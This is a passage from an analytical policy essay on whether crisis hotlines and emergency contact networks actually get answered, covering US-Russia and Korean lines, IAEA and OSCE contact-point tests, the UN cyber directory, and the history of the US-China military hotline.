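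Much of the routine traffic has since disappeared. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, required regular notifications. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped sending them. The United States stopped providing data on its missiles and launchers that June. But Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters that Russia would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, according to China Daily. He would not say whether the notices would cover every test that New START had covered, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023).

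New START expired on 5 February 2026, and that September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a successor had not begun, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. The 1988 agreement is separate from the treaty and did not expire with it. In May 2026, Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* still described it as a model of risk reduction that can survive extreme political tension. In late 2024 the American centre was also handling notices about conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents, according to Gamberini's *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. Both centres were open around the clock in November 2026, according to Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, which discusses them as a model for an AI channel.

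These accounts make it likely that someone in each capital would still answer an urgent message, but they don't show how much practice the staff now get. Missile tests are far rarer than the events New START covered, so a watch officer who used to translate Russian notices on most shifts may now go days without one.

### Does routine traffic keep a line ready?

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2022), Leah Walker argues that operators must use hotlines regularly so that they stay available and up to date. The best evidence is the NRRC message of September 2001, when trained staff sent an unusual message over equipment they used every day. The ground line in Syria also supports her argument, because by the time of the September 2017 strikes, the American team had been speaking to the Russian headquarters for weeks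 and knew whom to call.

The India-Pakistan case is weaker evidence than it seems. The DGMO hotline carried the ceasefire call in May 2025, but the evidence for weekly calls comes from a year later, so the weekly calls may have started because of the crisis. A willingness to talk could also explain both the routine calls and the answered emergency call.

Walker adds that a participant "might decide to simply not pick up the phone", and the Korean record shows that years of practice do not prevent this. The North's liaison officers had been taking calls for a year and a half before their government decided in April 2023 that they should stop. Lenta.ru's *Возобновление контактов Пентагона и Минобороны России* (2026) reports that in March 2022 Russia's defence minister and top general were refusing calls from their American counterparts. Russian officers had answered the first test of the new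 deconfliction line only weeks earlier. Routine calls keep the equipment and the duty officers ready, but they do little to make an unwilling government talk.

### What a missed call can warn of

A missed routine call could be an early warning that relations are about to get worse, and the Korean record offers some support for this. North Korea cut the lines on 9 June 2020 and blew up the two governments' joint liaison office in Kaesong a week later. But it had already been making public threats over the leaflets, so people following the news had warning before the calls went unanswered.

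Answered calls are an even less reliable sign of calm. In October 2021 North Korea reopened its hotlines with South Korea three days after announcing a missile test, and it kept answering through 2022, when it launched more missiles than in any previous year. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke on 18 February 2022, six days before Russia invaded Ukraine.

A late or missed call can also be a false alarm. The DGMO call on 12 May 2025 was hours late, and nothing followed. If two governments spoke twice a day, or 730 times a year, and 1 per cent of calls failed for some harmless reason, there would be about seven harmless failures a year. The North has deliberately stopped answering four times in nearly eleven years, or 0.37 times a year. At those rates, the chance that a single missed call was the start of a deliberate cut would be about 5 per cent.

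Two missed calls in a row are much stronger evidence of a deliberate cut than one. If harmless failures are independent, two in a row should happen only about 0.07 times a year, so the chance that the cut is deliberate rises to about 84 per cent. However, a broken cable can cause many missed calls in a row. A second line on a separate route helps to distinguish a fault from a deliberate cut, because one fault is unlikely to disable both lines. In April 2023, calls on the liaison and military lines began to go unanswered at the same time, which suggested that Pyongyang had decided to stop answering.

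### Calls that are easy to cut

Some of this evidence counts against having a daily call. A government can refuse the call whenever it wants to show displeasure and lose almost nothing by doing so. It can then offer to resume the calls as if that were a concession. When North Korea reopened the lines in October 2021, some experts suspected it was trying to extract concessions from abroad. Governments have less reason to cut a line that both sides keep only for emergencies, because on most days nobody would notice.

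But a caller who relies on an emergency-only line may not learn that nobody answers it until an emergency. South Korea has known since April 2023 that the North does not answer, so its commanders can plan to use loudspeakers. With an emergency-only line, they might have found out only after the mine explosion of September 2026. This seems a good reason for the caller to accept the risk of a cut, although knowing that the other side does not answer does not restore contact.

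The Syria line shows that a public announcement can be misleading. After American missiles hit a Syrian air base, Russia said it would suspend the line from midnight on 8 April 2017. The Pentagon confirmed the suspension but said contacts over Syria continued. In June the Americans shot down a Syrian jet, and Moscow warned that it would treat coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets. Yet by August officers on the two sides were speaking ten or more times a day, and American commanders described the contacts as resilient. Outsiders who relied on Moscow's statements would have thought the channel much weaker than it was, and they could not check the officers' call logs, which were not public.

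The NRRCs are harder to use for such a gesture because they serve several agreements. In 2023 Russia protested by stopping the New START notices, but it kept its centre open and continued the launch notices. If a channel carries only one kind of routine message, a government can't protest by stopping part of the traffic and keeping the rest.

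## How nuclear-accident and cyber contact networks measure response

The call logs of bilateral hotlines are usually secret. Some networks with dozens of member states are more open, because a central office tests the members' contacts and reports the results to all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs one for nuclear accidents. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 participating states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, runs one for cyber incidents. The UN opened a worldwide directory for cyber incidents in 2024.

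In each network, governments name contact points, offices or officials that others can reach in an emergency. The simplest test is a communication check, a message sent only to see whether a contact point replies. Cyber diplomats often call it a ping. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), says a ping measures how long the contact point takes to respond. It surveyed existing directories of contact points and found that only a few of the offices in charge of the directories ran such tests.

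### Nuclear accidents

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union did not announce it publicly until two days later, when Swedish detectors had already picked up the radiation. That September, governments adopted the Early Notification Convention, which requires a state to report an accident whose radiation could affect other countries. Its parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. By the end of 2024 it had 134 parties, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025).

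The IAEA tests these arrangements with Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, at three levels. The first, ConvEx-1, checks whether a national authority can respond to an alert at any hour. The authority and the IAEA's emergency centre must make contact within a set time, and the IAEA also confirms its contact details for the authority.

In 2024 only 42 per cent of emergency contact points confirmed a test message from the IAEA, down from 51 per cent in 2023. The tests used the agency's emergency website and other channels, such as e-mail and fax.

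The 58 per cent that did not confirm is a share of contact points, and a country can have more than one, so the share of governments out of reach may have been smaller. If a country had two contact points, and each confirmed 42 per cent of messages independently, at least one of them would confirm 66 per cent of the time. Some officials may also have read the message without confirming it, and it is unclear from the review whether they had to confirm on every channel or only on one. The same review describes participation in most ConvEx-1 and ConvEx-2 exercises as high, which is consistent with the 58 per cent figure if many governments take part but some of their contact points do not respond.

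Still, in a real emergency the sender can't assume that an unconfirmed message was received. The IAEA shares its exercise schedule with member states in advance to encourage them to take part. If that schedule included the communication tests, a surprise test would probably have produced a response rate below 42 per cent.

The average also doesn't show how countries differ. A government with dozens of reactors has more reason to staff an emergency desk at night than a government with none. A hotline has to work between two particular states, and an average over more than a hundred is weak evidence of whether any given pair could reach each other.

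The IAEA says it is working with contact points to keep the channels effective. It holds workshops on the emergency website and planned to launch a new version in 2026 that also works on mobile phones. Mobile access would help officials who missed messages because they were away from their desks, but not if the address was wrong or nobody was on duty. The published percentage does not separate these causes. Understaffing is plausible, since countries rated staffing for response organisations among their weakest areas when they assessed their own preparedness in 2024.

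ConvEx-2 exercises go beyond the first reply to test whether authorities exchange information quickly and correctly and can arrange help. Some concentrate on one task, such as informing the public, which participants from 28 countries practised in February 2025. In four others, hosted by South Korea, Malawi, the United States and Slovenia between November 2024 and April 2025, participants practised working out what had happened at a damaged site and what would happen next. These exercises can find faults that a ping would miss, such as a contact point that acknowledges an alert within minutes but passes on the wrong reading.

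The IAEA holds a full-scale exercise, ConvEx-3, every three to five years. The most recent one simulated a large release of radioactive material from Romania's Cernavodă power plant on 24 and 25 June 2025. It lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA (2025). Romania made a simulated request for assistance, and field teams from eight countries practised measuring radiation. The participants therefore had to make decisions and send people, as well as acknowledge messages.

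The IAEA also evaluates these exercises. After the 2013 exercise, which simulated a radiological emergency in Morocco, the lead evaluator, Martincic, prepared a report that assessed how the participating states and organisations responded and made recommendations. The agency planned a technical meeting to analyse the outcome of the 2025 exercise. But an exercise this large cannot be a surprise. Countries registered for the 2025 exercise beforehand and the IAEA gave them online training in May, so a good result shows how well a government can respond with a month's preparation.

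The IAEA has an advantage over a bilateral hotline because it does not depend entirely on governments to report incidents. In 2024 it learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological sites or activities. National authorities reported some, and the agency learned of others through earthquake alerts and the press. It can therefore ask a government about an event the government has not reported.

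A real incident provides some evidence about the first steps of reporting. The United Arab Emirates hosted the ConvEx-3 exercise in 2021, and on 17 May 2026 an incident occurred at its Barakah nuclear plant. An IAEA mission later reviewed the operator's response and its communications with the national regulator. WAM's *IAEA commends UAE's nuclear emergency preparedness, longstanding cooperation* (2026) reports that the mission found the operator had managed the incident effectively and the regulator had monitored the response. Some caution is warranted because WAM is the Emirati state news agency and the government had requested the mission. The finding also concerns communication inside one country, and it is hard to know how much an exercise held five years earlier contributed.

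### Cyber contact points in the OSCE

The OSCE's network is based on the eighth of its 16 confidence-building measures for cyberspace, which are voluntary steps meant to reduce mistrust. Each state names a contact point for cyber incidents. Under the text published by the Cyber Policy Portal, states update their contact details every year and report any change within 30 days.

If governments followed the 30-day rule, the directory would have far fewer wrong entries than if they corrected them only in the annual update. If each official stays in the post for three years and can leave at any time of year, annual corrections would leave an entry wrong for an average of six months out of every 36. At any moment, nine or ten of the 57 states would have the wrong person listed. Under the 30-day rule, an entry would be wrong for at most one month in 36, which would leave one or two wrong entries.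 UNIDIR advises the offices that run directories to ask for updates regularly, because contact details go out of date.

The OSCE runs regular communication checks to test the network, and holds annual meetings, study visits and online sessions with experts. Cybil Portal's *Strengthening the work of the CBM 8 PoC crisis communication network* describes a project to make the checks more frequent and broader. The project also arranged visits between "non-like-minded" states so that officials would know the people they might have to call.

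At the network's fourth annual meeting, an OSCE official reported that 98 per cent of participating states, all but one, had named at least one contact point. That figure does not measure whether the contacts respond. The nuclear conventions require governments to name contacts, but IAEA figures show that fewer than half of those contacts confirmed a test message in 2024. To judge the OSCE's network in the same way, an outsider would need the deadline for each check and the share of contact points that met it.

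The OSCE measure also calls for states to set up rapid communication at "policy levels of authority", so that a government can raise a concern as a matter of national security. A check that a technician can acknowledge does not test communication at that level. A broader check could have the technician get a reply from a named policy official by a deadline, which would show whether the technician's office can reach the official's.

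### The UN directory

UN member states agreed in 2022 to create a global directory of diplomatic and technical cyber contacts. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which runs it, invited nominations on 8 January 2024. Ninety-two states had responded by 9 May, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The number reached 116 by February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), and passed 120 by that October.

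About 62 per cent of the UN's 193 members were therefore in the directory. If their contact points replied as often as the IAEA's did in 2024, a message to a randomly chosen member state would have about a 26 per cent chance of getting a reply. The true figure may be higher or lower, but a directory needs both many nominations and a high reply rate to be of much use.

The disarmament office announced the first ping, set for 10 June 2024, at least a month ahead. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* later reported that most states had named contacts and taken part. This is too vague to use as a reply rate, because "most" could mean most UN members or most states in the directory. The report also doesn't give reply times.

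An announced test makes sense for a new directory because the addresses need to be confirmed first, and a warning gives governments a reason to check them. Once they have, further announced tests add little.

The office also scheduled a simulation exercise for March 2025, in which states would practise using the directory. An early working paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *Working paper puts forth initial proposals*, had suggested holding a first tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, in late 2023 or early 2024. The paper proposed that these exercises be voluntary and that contact points meet online beforehand. Voluntary exercises probably attract the better-prepared governments, so their results would tend to make the network look more responsive than it is.

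The UN working group that created the directory ended in 2025. That October, UNIDIR held a meeting on the directory's transition and further development, the subject of UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025).

### What each type of exercise can test

The three networks use several types of exercise, and no type tests all five conditions well.

| Type of exercise | Connection | Answering | Authority | Credibility | Reporting |
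|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced check | Yes | Only when staff expect it | No | No | No |
| No-notice check | Yes | Yes, if the hour is random | Only if a senior official must reply | No | No |
| Tabletop exercise | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Full-scale exercise | Yes | Yes, but with warning | If real decision-makers take part | Partly | If it begins at the site of the incident |

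Surprise checks can reveal gaps in cover that announced checks miss. An office that works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays is open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, yet it could pass hundreds of announced checks on weekday mornings. If checks came at random hours and required an immediate reply, it would pass only 24 per cent of them. Its chance of passing four in a row would be 0.3 per cent, so four such checks would almost certainly expose the gap.

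A long deadline removes most of this benefit. With 48 hours to reply, the same office would pass about nine in ten random checks, failing only those that arrived between Friday evening and Saturday morning. A reply within 48 hours might be soon enough for a request about a slow-moving computer virus, but in the invented case of the runaway boat, Washington had less than two hours.

Tabletop exercises are better suited to testing authority and credibility, because participants can discuss who would have to approve a reply and whether they would believe the other side's explanation. They may discover that two ministries each expect the other to make the call. But they do not have to find a working number at 03:00, and they know that nothing will happen if they trust the wrong message. They may also be more junior or more cooperative than the people who would decide in a crisis.

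A full-scale exercise can test the whole sequence if it starts with an alarm at a power plant instead of a finished message on the national contact point's screen. The operator then has to recognise the problem and tell the regulator before the contact point has anything to report. Even a good full-scale exercise gives only limited evidence about credibility, because everyone knows the accident is invented and no government suspects the sender of hiding an attack.

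The types therefore work best together. A no-notice check takes little enough effort to repeat at different hours, and it can show whether the contact details still work months after a larger exercise. An exercise like ConvEx-3 takes too much effort to run that often, but it can uncover problems that would never appear in a list of reply times.

### Would rivals accept a neutral tester?

Rival governments already take part in tests that a neutral office runs. Pakistan hosted a ConvEx-2 exercise in October 2024, and the United States hosted one the following March. Russia and the United States both belong to the OSCE. *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?*, a paper from the Russian think tank PIR Center, compares national proposals for the UN directory. One proposal called for regular communication checks. It also called for states to nominate the contact points they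 already had in regional networks, as Russia's proposal did. That overlap concerns whom to nominate, so it is weak evidence that Russia would welcome a neutral sender.

This approach is harder to apply to a bilateral hotline. The IAEA's review gives one average for the whole network, so it doesn't identify a government that failed the test. With only two members, each government could work out the other's record from the average and its own. Armed forces would also object to an outside office holding their reply times at different hours, which could reveal when a command post is short of staff.

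If an office in Vienna sent one message to Washington and another to Beijing, it would learn nothing about the circuit between the two capitals. It also would not learn whether either government was willing to answer the other, since a duty officer might reply at once to Vienna and ignore the rival.

A neutral body could solve this problem by picking a random hour for each check and telling only the calling side, shortly in advance. The caller would send a test message over the real hotline, and each side would report when the message left, when it arrived and when the acknowledgement came. The two governments would take turns as caller. The neutral body would not need access to the equipment or any real messages, and it could publish only the number of checks and the share that met the deadline. If the two sides reported different times, the neutral body would know that something was wrong,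 but not which side was at fault.

The caller would have to label each message as a test, since an unexplained message on an emergency line could cause alarm. A labeled message couldn't test credibility, but it would still give much better evidence than an announced call of whether the other side answers.

Whether governments would accept a neutral tester depends largely on how much they value the freedom not to answer. North Korea can ignore Seoul's daily calls with few consequences. If it had accepted a neutral tester, a published count would also record its silence, and it would have to explain itself to more than one government. Neutral testing would help a caller who fears being ignored, but it would not appeal to a government that uses silence as a signal, as China has done on its military line with the United States. Rivals are therefore more likely to accept neutral checks of the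 technical offices that handle accidents and cyber incidents than of the lines between their defence ministers or leaders.

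## Whether an official with authority will talk in a crisis

A neutral tester could show that a duty officer in Beijing replies at 03:00, but not whether anyone senior would then come to the phone. The lines between the United States and China are useful for studying this difference because Chinese staff have sometimes answered when no official with authority would talk.

### Two lines and their rules

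The older line connects the US and Chinese presidents. Freeman and McFarland recount that in April 1998 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, and the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, announced a secure telephone link to help the leaders talk "rapidly, directly and candidly". In principle, authority is not a problem on this line, because each president can speak for a whole government.

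The military line, the DTL, took longer to arrange. According to Kan's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014), a report for the US Congress, staff discussed the line in 2003 and the United States formally proposed it in February 2004, but got no encouraging reply until June 2007. The two sides signed an agreement in February 2008. An earlier agreement, in January 1998, set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but did not provide a way to communicate during a crisis. Cao's *Sino-US deal on military hotline inked* (2008) quotes Chinese defence officials as saying that the line would provide "instant contact", especially during emergencies.

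In practice, US and Chinese defence officials make an appointment to talk, and the other side has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. The rules that the two defence ministries added in September 2015 are tighter. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), the caller should give 48 hours' notice but can skip it in a crisis. The other side should reply yes or no in writing within 24 hours, and the call should "preferably" take place within 48 hours of the request. If the requested official is unavailable in a crisis, the receiving side can offer another, and either side can propose someone more junior.

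In the invented case of the runaway boat, Washington could have requested a call at 02:20 without notice. Beijing could have waited until 02:00 the next morning to reply, 22 hours after the boat reached the patrol ship, and still followed the rules. It could also have refused the call, because the arrangement is voluntary and a written refusal counts as a reply. The rules set a deadline for replying but only a preference for when an official with authority should talk.

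### What happened when Washington called

The first crisis after the presidential line opened came within about a year, in 1999, when NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. The Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts. Jiang was the most powerful official in China and still refused to talk, so a direct line between leaders does not guarantee that they will use it in a crisis.

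On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where the People's Liberation Army (PLA) held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

The American ambassador in Beijing in 2001, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific. On a visit in 1997 he had told a Chinese naval officer that during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 he remembered "wishing I had your telephone number". An American military magazine suggested that getting the number was the most important result of the visit. In 2001, neither the foreign ministry nor the PLA answered or returned his calls at first. Freeman and McFarland say the foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer him, while Passey (2024), in *Why Military-To-Military Communication With China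 Won't Stop A War*, says he waited 12 hours to meet its officials. President George W. Bush had no more success. Michael Green, who then worked on Asia at the White House, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang.

The early calls on the DTL were calmer. In April 2008 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the first test call to his Chinese counterpart, Liang Guanglie, and congratulated him on his recent promotion, according to Baker's *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008). A month later an American admiral used the line to discuss two transport planes taking earthquake relief to Sichuan.

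David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the hotline with China, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans who rang with congratulations on a Chinese holiday. When the subject was more sensitive, the staff would promise to call back once their leaders were willing to talk, but Sedney said that no call followed. If he is right, the line would have had an excellent record of answered calls in those years, but that record would not have helped anyone predict whether a Chinese general would discuss a collision.

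In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. Gunness, who was then advising the head of the US Navy, says that a call went unanswered but that the two militaries did talk about 24 hours later. Kan reports that Gates told journalists on 18 March that he had not used the DTL. Both accounts can be true if naval staff made the unanswered call, perhaps on another line. Haenle (2021), who was working at the White House at the time, writes in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* that direct dialogue with the Chinese military helped to resolve the incident. The episode is therefore evidence of a day's delay followed by a useful conversation, but it is weak evidence that the DTL itself failed, because Gates did not try it.

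The PLA may not have regarded the DTL as a crisis line in 2009. According to the top American officer at the time, the PLA's chief of general staff did not promise to use the line until May 2011. The Obama administration then began using it for routine conversations as well as crises, and senior officials on the two sides talked by phone in March, April and May 2013.

In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. The Americans radioed to ask for it back, and the ship's crew acknowledged the messages but then ignored them. The Americans had received an answer within minutes or hours, but nobody who answered would negotiate. Freeman and McFarland found no sign that either side used the Defense Telephone Link (DTL).

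General Milley's reassurance call of October 2020 is the clearest success. Rumours were circulating that the Trump administration planned to attack islands that China claims in the South China Sea. The South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* reported that officials from both militaries met in a new working group on crisis communications days before the American election. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had also passed Chinese worries to the Pentagon. Milley was therefore offering reassurance that Beijing badly wanted, and his Chinese counterpart only had to listen. This shows that a senior Chinese officer will take a call when the news is welcome, but it is much weaker evidence that he would take one that required him to order a ship to hold its fire.

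Milley's authority was also limited. As the top general, he could describe what American forces were preparing to do, but only the president could decide whether to attack.

The next crisis came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Neither Milley nor the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could reach a Chinese counterpart. In February 2023, Austin requested a call within hours of the US shooting down the balloon, but the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, declined. His ministry published its reason five days later. China followed the 2015 rules if it sent its refusal in writing within a day. The rules also let either side suggest a more junior official, but neither Fortune nor Freeman and McFarland mention such an offer.

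### Did Beijing suspend the line in 2022?

Accounts conflict on the DTL's status after Pelosi's visit. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 and agreed to unfreeze it in November 2023. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* says more broadly that Beijing suspended military communication channels. Freeman and McFarland say only that Austin and Milley could not get through.

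In February 2023, during the supposed suspension, Austin's request for a call about the balloon went over the DTL, and Beijing turned it down and gave a reason. The link could still carry a request, and someone was there to receive it. "Suspended" therefore describes the conversations between senior officials better than it describes the line. Beijing may have told Washington privately in August 2022 that it would take no calls, which would have had much the same effect in a crisis as suspending the line.

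### The argument for not answering

Some American officials think Beijing leaves calls unanswered on purpose. In Breaking Defense's *Why a US Navy admiral says China won't pick up the military hotline*, Rear Admiral Michael Studeman, a career intelligence officer, explains why. As he understands it, Beijing believes that American commanders carry out more risky operations because they can use a hotline to talk their way out of trouble after a collision near China's coast. Beijing therefore expects them to be more careful if it withholds the hotline.

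Freeman and McFarland describe the same idea as "seatbelts for speeders", because a driver who feels protected may drive faster. Economists call this moral hazard. Each step of the Chinese argument is open to objections, some stronger than others.

A hotline plausibly limits the damage an incident does, which is why American officials want hotlines. But it can encourage risk-taking only among people who expect it to work, and by 2023 no American planner could have assumed that China would answer. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the region, said that July that he had been asking to speak to his Chinese counterparts for more than two years. Even an answered call would leave some of the damage in place. In 2001 a prompt conversation might have brought the crew home sooner, but the damaged plane would still have been on a Chinese airfield.

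It is more doubtful that less dangerous incidents lead to more operations. The EP-3 was flying near China seven years before the DTL existed. Green says Beijing does not want "to make it easy for us to do what we are already doing", which implies that the Americans would do it anyway. The number of patrols depends on what Washington wants to learn about Chinese forces and on a legal dispute. China objects to military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the US Navy sails there partly to show that it does not accept such claims. A hotline seems more likely to affect smaller choices, such as how close a pilot flies or whether a captain holds course when a Chinese ship blocks the way.

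There is also little evidence that silence makes American commanders more cautious. Haenle reports that military exchanges between the United States and China fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year under President Trump, while both countries' operations in the South China Sea and the Taiwan Strait increased. If silence deterred American commanders, their operations should have declined as contact did. The comparison is rough, because exchanges include visits and exercises as well as calls, and worsening relations could explain both trends. Still, anyone who thinks silence deters has to explain why American operations increased.

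Withholding the hotline also makes the remaining operations more dangerous. The expected harm in a year is the number of risky operations, multiplied by the chance that each causes an incident and by the average harm per incident. Suppose 1,000 operations a year each have a 1 in 500 chance of causing an incident, so two incidents are expected. If withholding the hotline cuts the operations to 800, the expected number falls to 1.6. But if having nobody to talk to doubles the harm of each incident, those 1.6 do as much damage as 3.2 would have done with a hotline. The number of operations would have to fall by more than half to reduce the expected harm. China might accept greater expected harm in return for fewer patrols, because it objects to the patrols themselves as well as to the accidents.

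Another difficulty is that China has reason not to carry out its threat of silence. A reputation for not answering might make a pilot more careful before a collision, but once planes have collided, silence exposes China's own forces to whatever happens next. American planners may therefore expect Beijing to answer if a crisis frightens it enough, and the 2020 call gives them grounds to. That expectation makes the threat a weaker deterrent.

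Another Chinese objection, separate from deterrence, is that hotlines and codes of conduct treat American patrols as normal, when Beijing wants them to stop. A defence ministry spokesman, Tan Kefei, said in 2021 that Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while increasing its forces in the region. According to Kan, PLA officers at a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010 denied that an accident was possible and said that another collision would be entirely America's fault. Two months later Liang, the defence minister, was less categorical, comparing the danger to a gun that goes off while someone is cleaning it.

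Taking a call about a collision need not mean approving of the patrol, though the worry that it might confer legitimacy is understandable. American and Chinese officials held regular talks from the 1950s until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971 without either government recognising the other. Freeman and McFarland note that these talks may have been little more than structured shouting matches, yet are credited with reducing the risk of war several times.

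Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick call could end a crisis before China had gained anything. Hu Bo of Peking University points to the imbalance of power between China and the United States. He argues that the Soviet Union could risk being more open because it was roughly as powerful as the United States. But Yang Yi, who once headed a strategy institute at the National Defense University, has called for high-level military exchanges to resume in order to "enhance trust and dispel doubts".

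### Waiting for the party leadership

A different explanation is that Chinese officers are not allowed to talk. The PLA answers to the Communist Party, and Freeman and McFarland describe a system built more to send orders down than to pass information up. A junior official who spoke to a foreign government without clearance could be accused of being under foreign influence. So the official passes the request up and waits while the top leaders confer. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that nobody wants to carry bad news to the top. He doubts the silence is a tactic: "I don't think they want to be unpredictable as a way to deter you."

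The staff Sedney dealt with did answer, but they lacked permission to say anything of substance. His experience contradicts Passey's stronger claim that without party authorisation "no one will ever answer the phone".

Other episodes suggest that information can move slowly between China's military and civilian leaders. After the PLA destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in January 2007, the foreign ministry said nothing to the outside world for 12 days. The PLA flew a new stealth fighter during Gates's visit to Beijing in January 2011, and China's leader, Hu Jintao, seemed surprised when Gates asked him about it. Gates later said that he did not think the PLA was disobeying its leaders, but that it did not seem to make a special effort to keep them informed.

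If Chinese officers are slow to answer because they are waiting for instructions, a caller should see a delay and then contact, whatever caused the crisis. The delays of 12 hours in 2001 and 24 hours in 2009 fit this well. If Beijing is withholding contact to punish or deter, a caller should see refusals mainly when American actions caused the crisis, and the refusals may come with a reason. The balloon call fits the second explanation better, since a minister who gives a political reason for refusing has presumably received his instructions. Jiang's silence in 1999 is harder to attribute to a lack of permission, although even he may have wanted his colleagues' agreement before speaking to Clinton.

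Both explanations are probably right some of the time, and they call for different remedies. Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's proposal for a text-only channel in which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally replying to it. This would help officers who are waiting for instructions, because they could confirm receipt without committing their government. More messages would be acknowledged, but the caller would still have to wait for someone with authority. If Beijing's leaders had decided to withhold contact, they could also order the junior official not to acknowledge messages.

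The 2015 rule that lets a more junior official take a call has a similar limit, because a Chinese substitute may be easier to find than the minister but is likely to have even less freedom to speak. The rule suits the American system, where more people down the chain of command can make decisions.

Callers can also have trouble knowing whom to ask for. By May 2021 Austin had tried three times to arrange talks with Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Chinese media complained that he had broken protocol by not asking for the defence minister. Kan describes an earlier vice-chairman as the PLA's highest-ranking officer, so Austin's choice made sense if he wanted someone with authority. In 2023 Austin did ask for the defence minister, Wei, who declined. Writing before the balloon, Haenle had noted more generally that the officials at either end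 of a line do not always have authority to negotiate for their governments.

### The thaw since November 2023

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to restore military contacts. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, Aquilino's successor, held a video call with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, according to The Watch. But two months later China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, describes the refusal as the first breakdown in a year.

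The next attempt came in October 2025, when the new American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia. They agreed to set up military channels, which Hegseth said would "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called his announcement a ritual that was unlikely to have any practical effect. In December, at annual talks in Washington, a Pentagon official again asked for a wider range of military communication, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing in May 2026. He was the first American defence chief in decades to join a president on a state visit to China, the South China Morning Post reported.

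After Xi visited Washington that September, Beijing announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments agreed to speed up this work when they announced the AI incident channel. But Diário de Notícias found no mention of the new military mechanism in the American statements after the summit.

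For two decades Washington asked for military channels and Beijing hesitated, but the roles now seem to have reversed. According to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, China proposed this memorandum and is keen to finish it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), published on 3 December, still described progress as slow. Authority can be a problem in Washington too if three parts of the government have to agree before anyone can sign.

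The US-China working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. Diário de Notícias and UA.News call this its first meeting, but a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called it the fourth, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The spokesman's count is more credible because a group of that name had already met in 2020. The Pentagon said the two sides discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, but gave no details.

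A Pentagon director for China and a PLA senior colonel led the delegations. Officials at that level can write procedures, but they would not decide how to respond to a collision. Experts cited in Kommersant think the group is too junior to handle a major crisis and that the existing arrangements work better for accidents at sea or in the air than for a confrontation over Taiwan.

Contacts between commanders may matter more. General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command covers the Taiwan Strait, met Paparo in Canada in late summer 2026, after a two-year break in talks at that level. Their ships and aircraft would be involved in a crisis, so a direct call between them could quickly connect the right people. Whether Yang could take such a call without asking Beijing is unknown. Recent reports suggest Paparo might visit China, which would make him the first holder of his post to do so since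 2015. Naval officers and other officials also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November for their second round of maritime safety talks of the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

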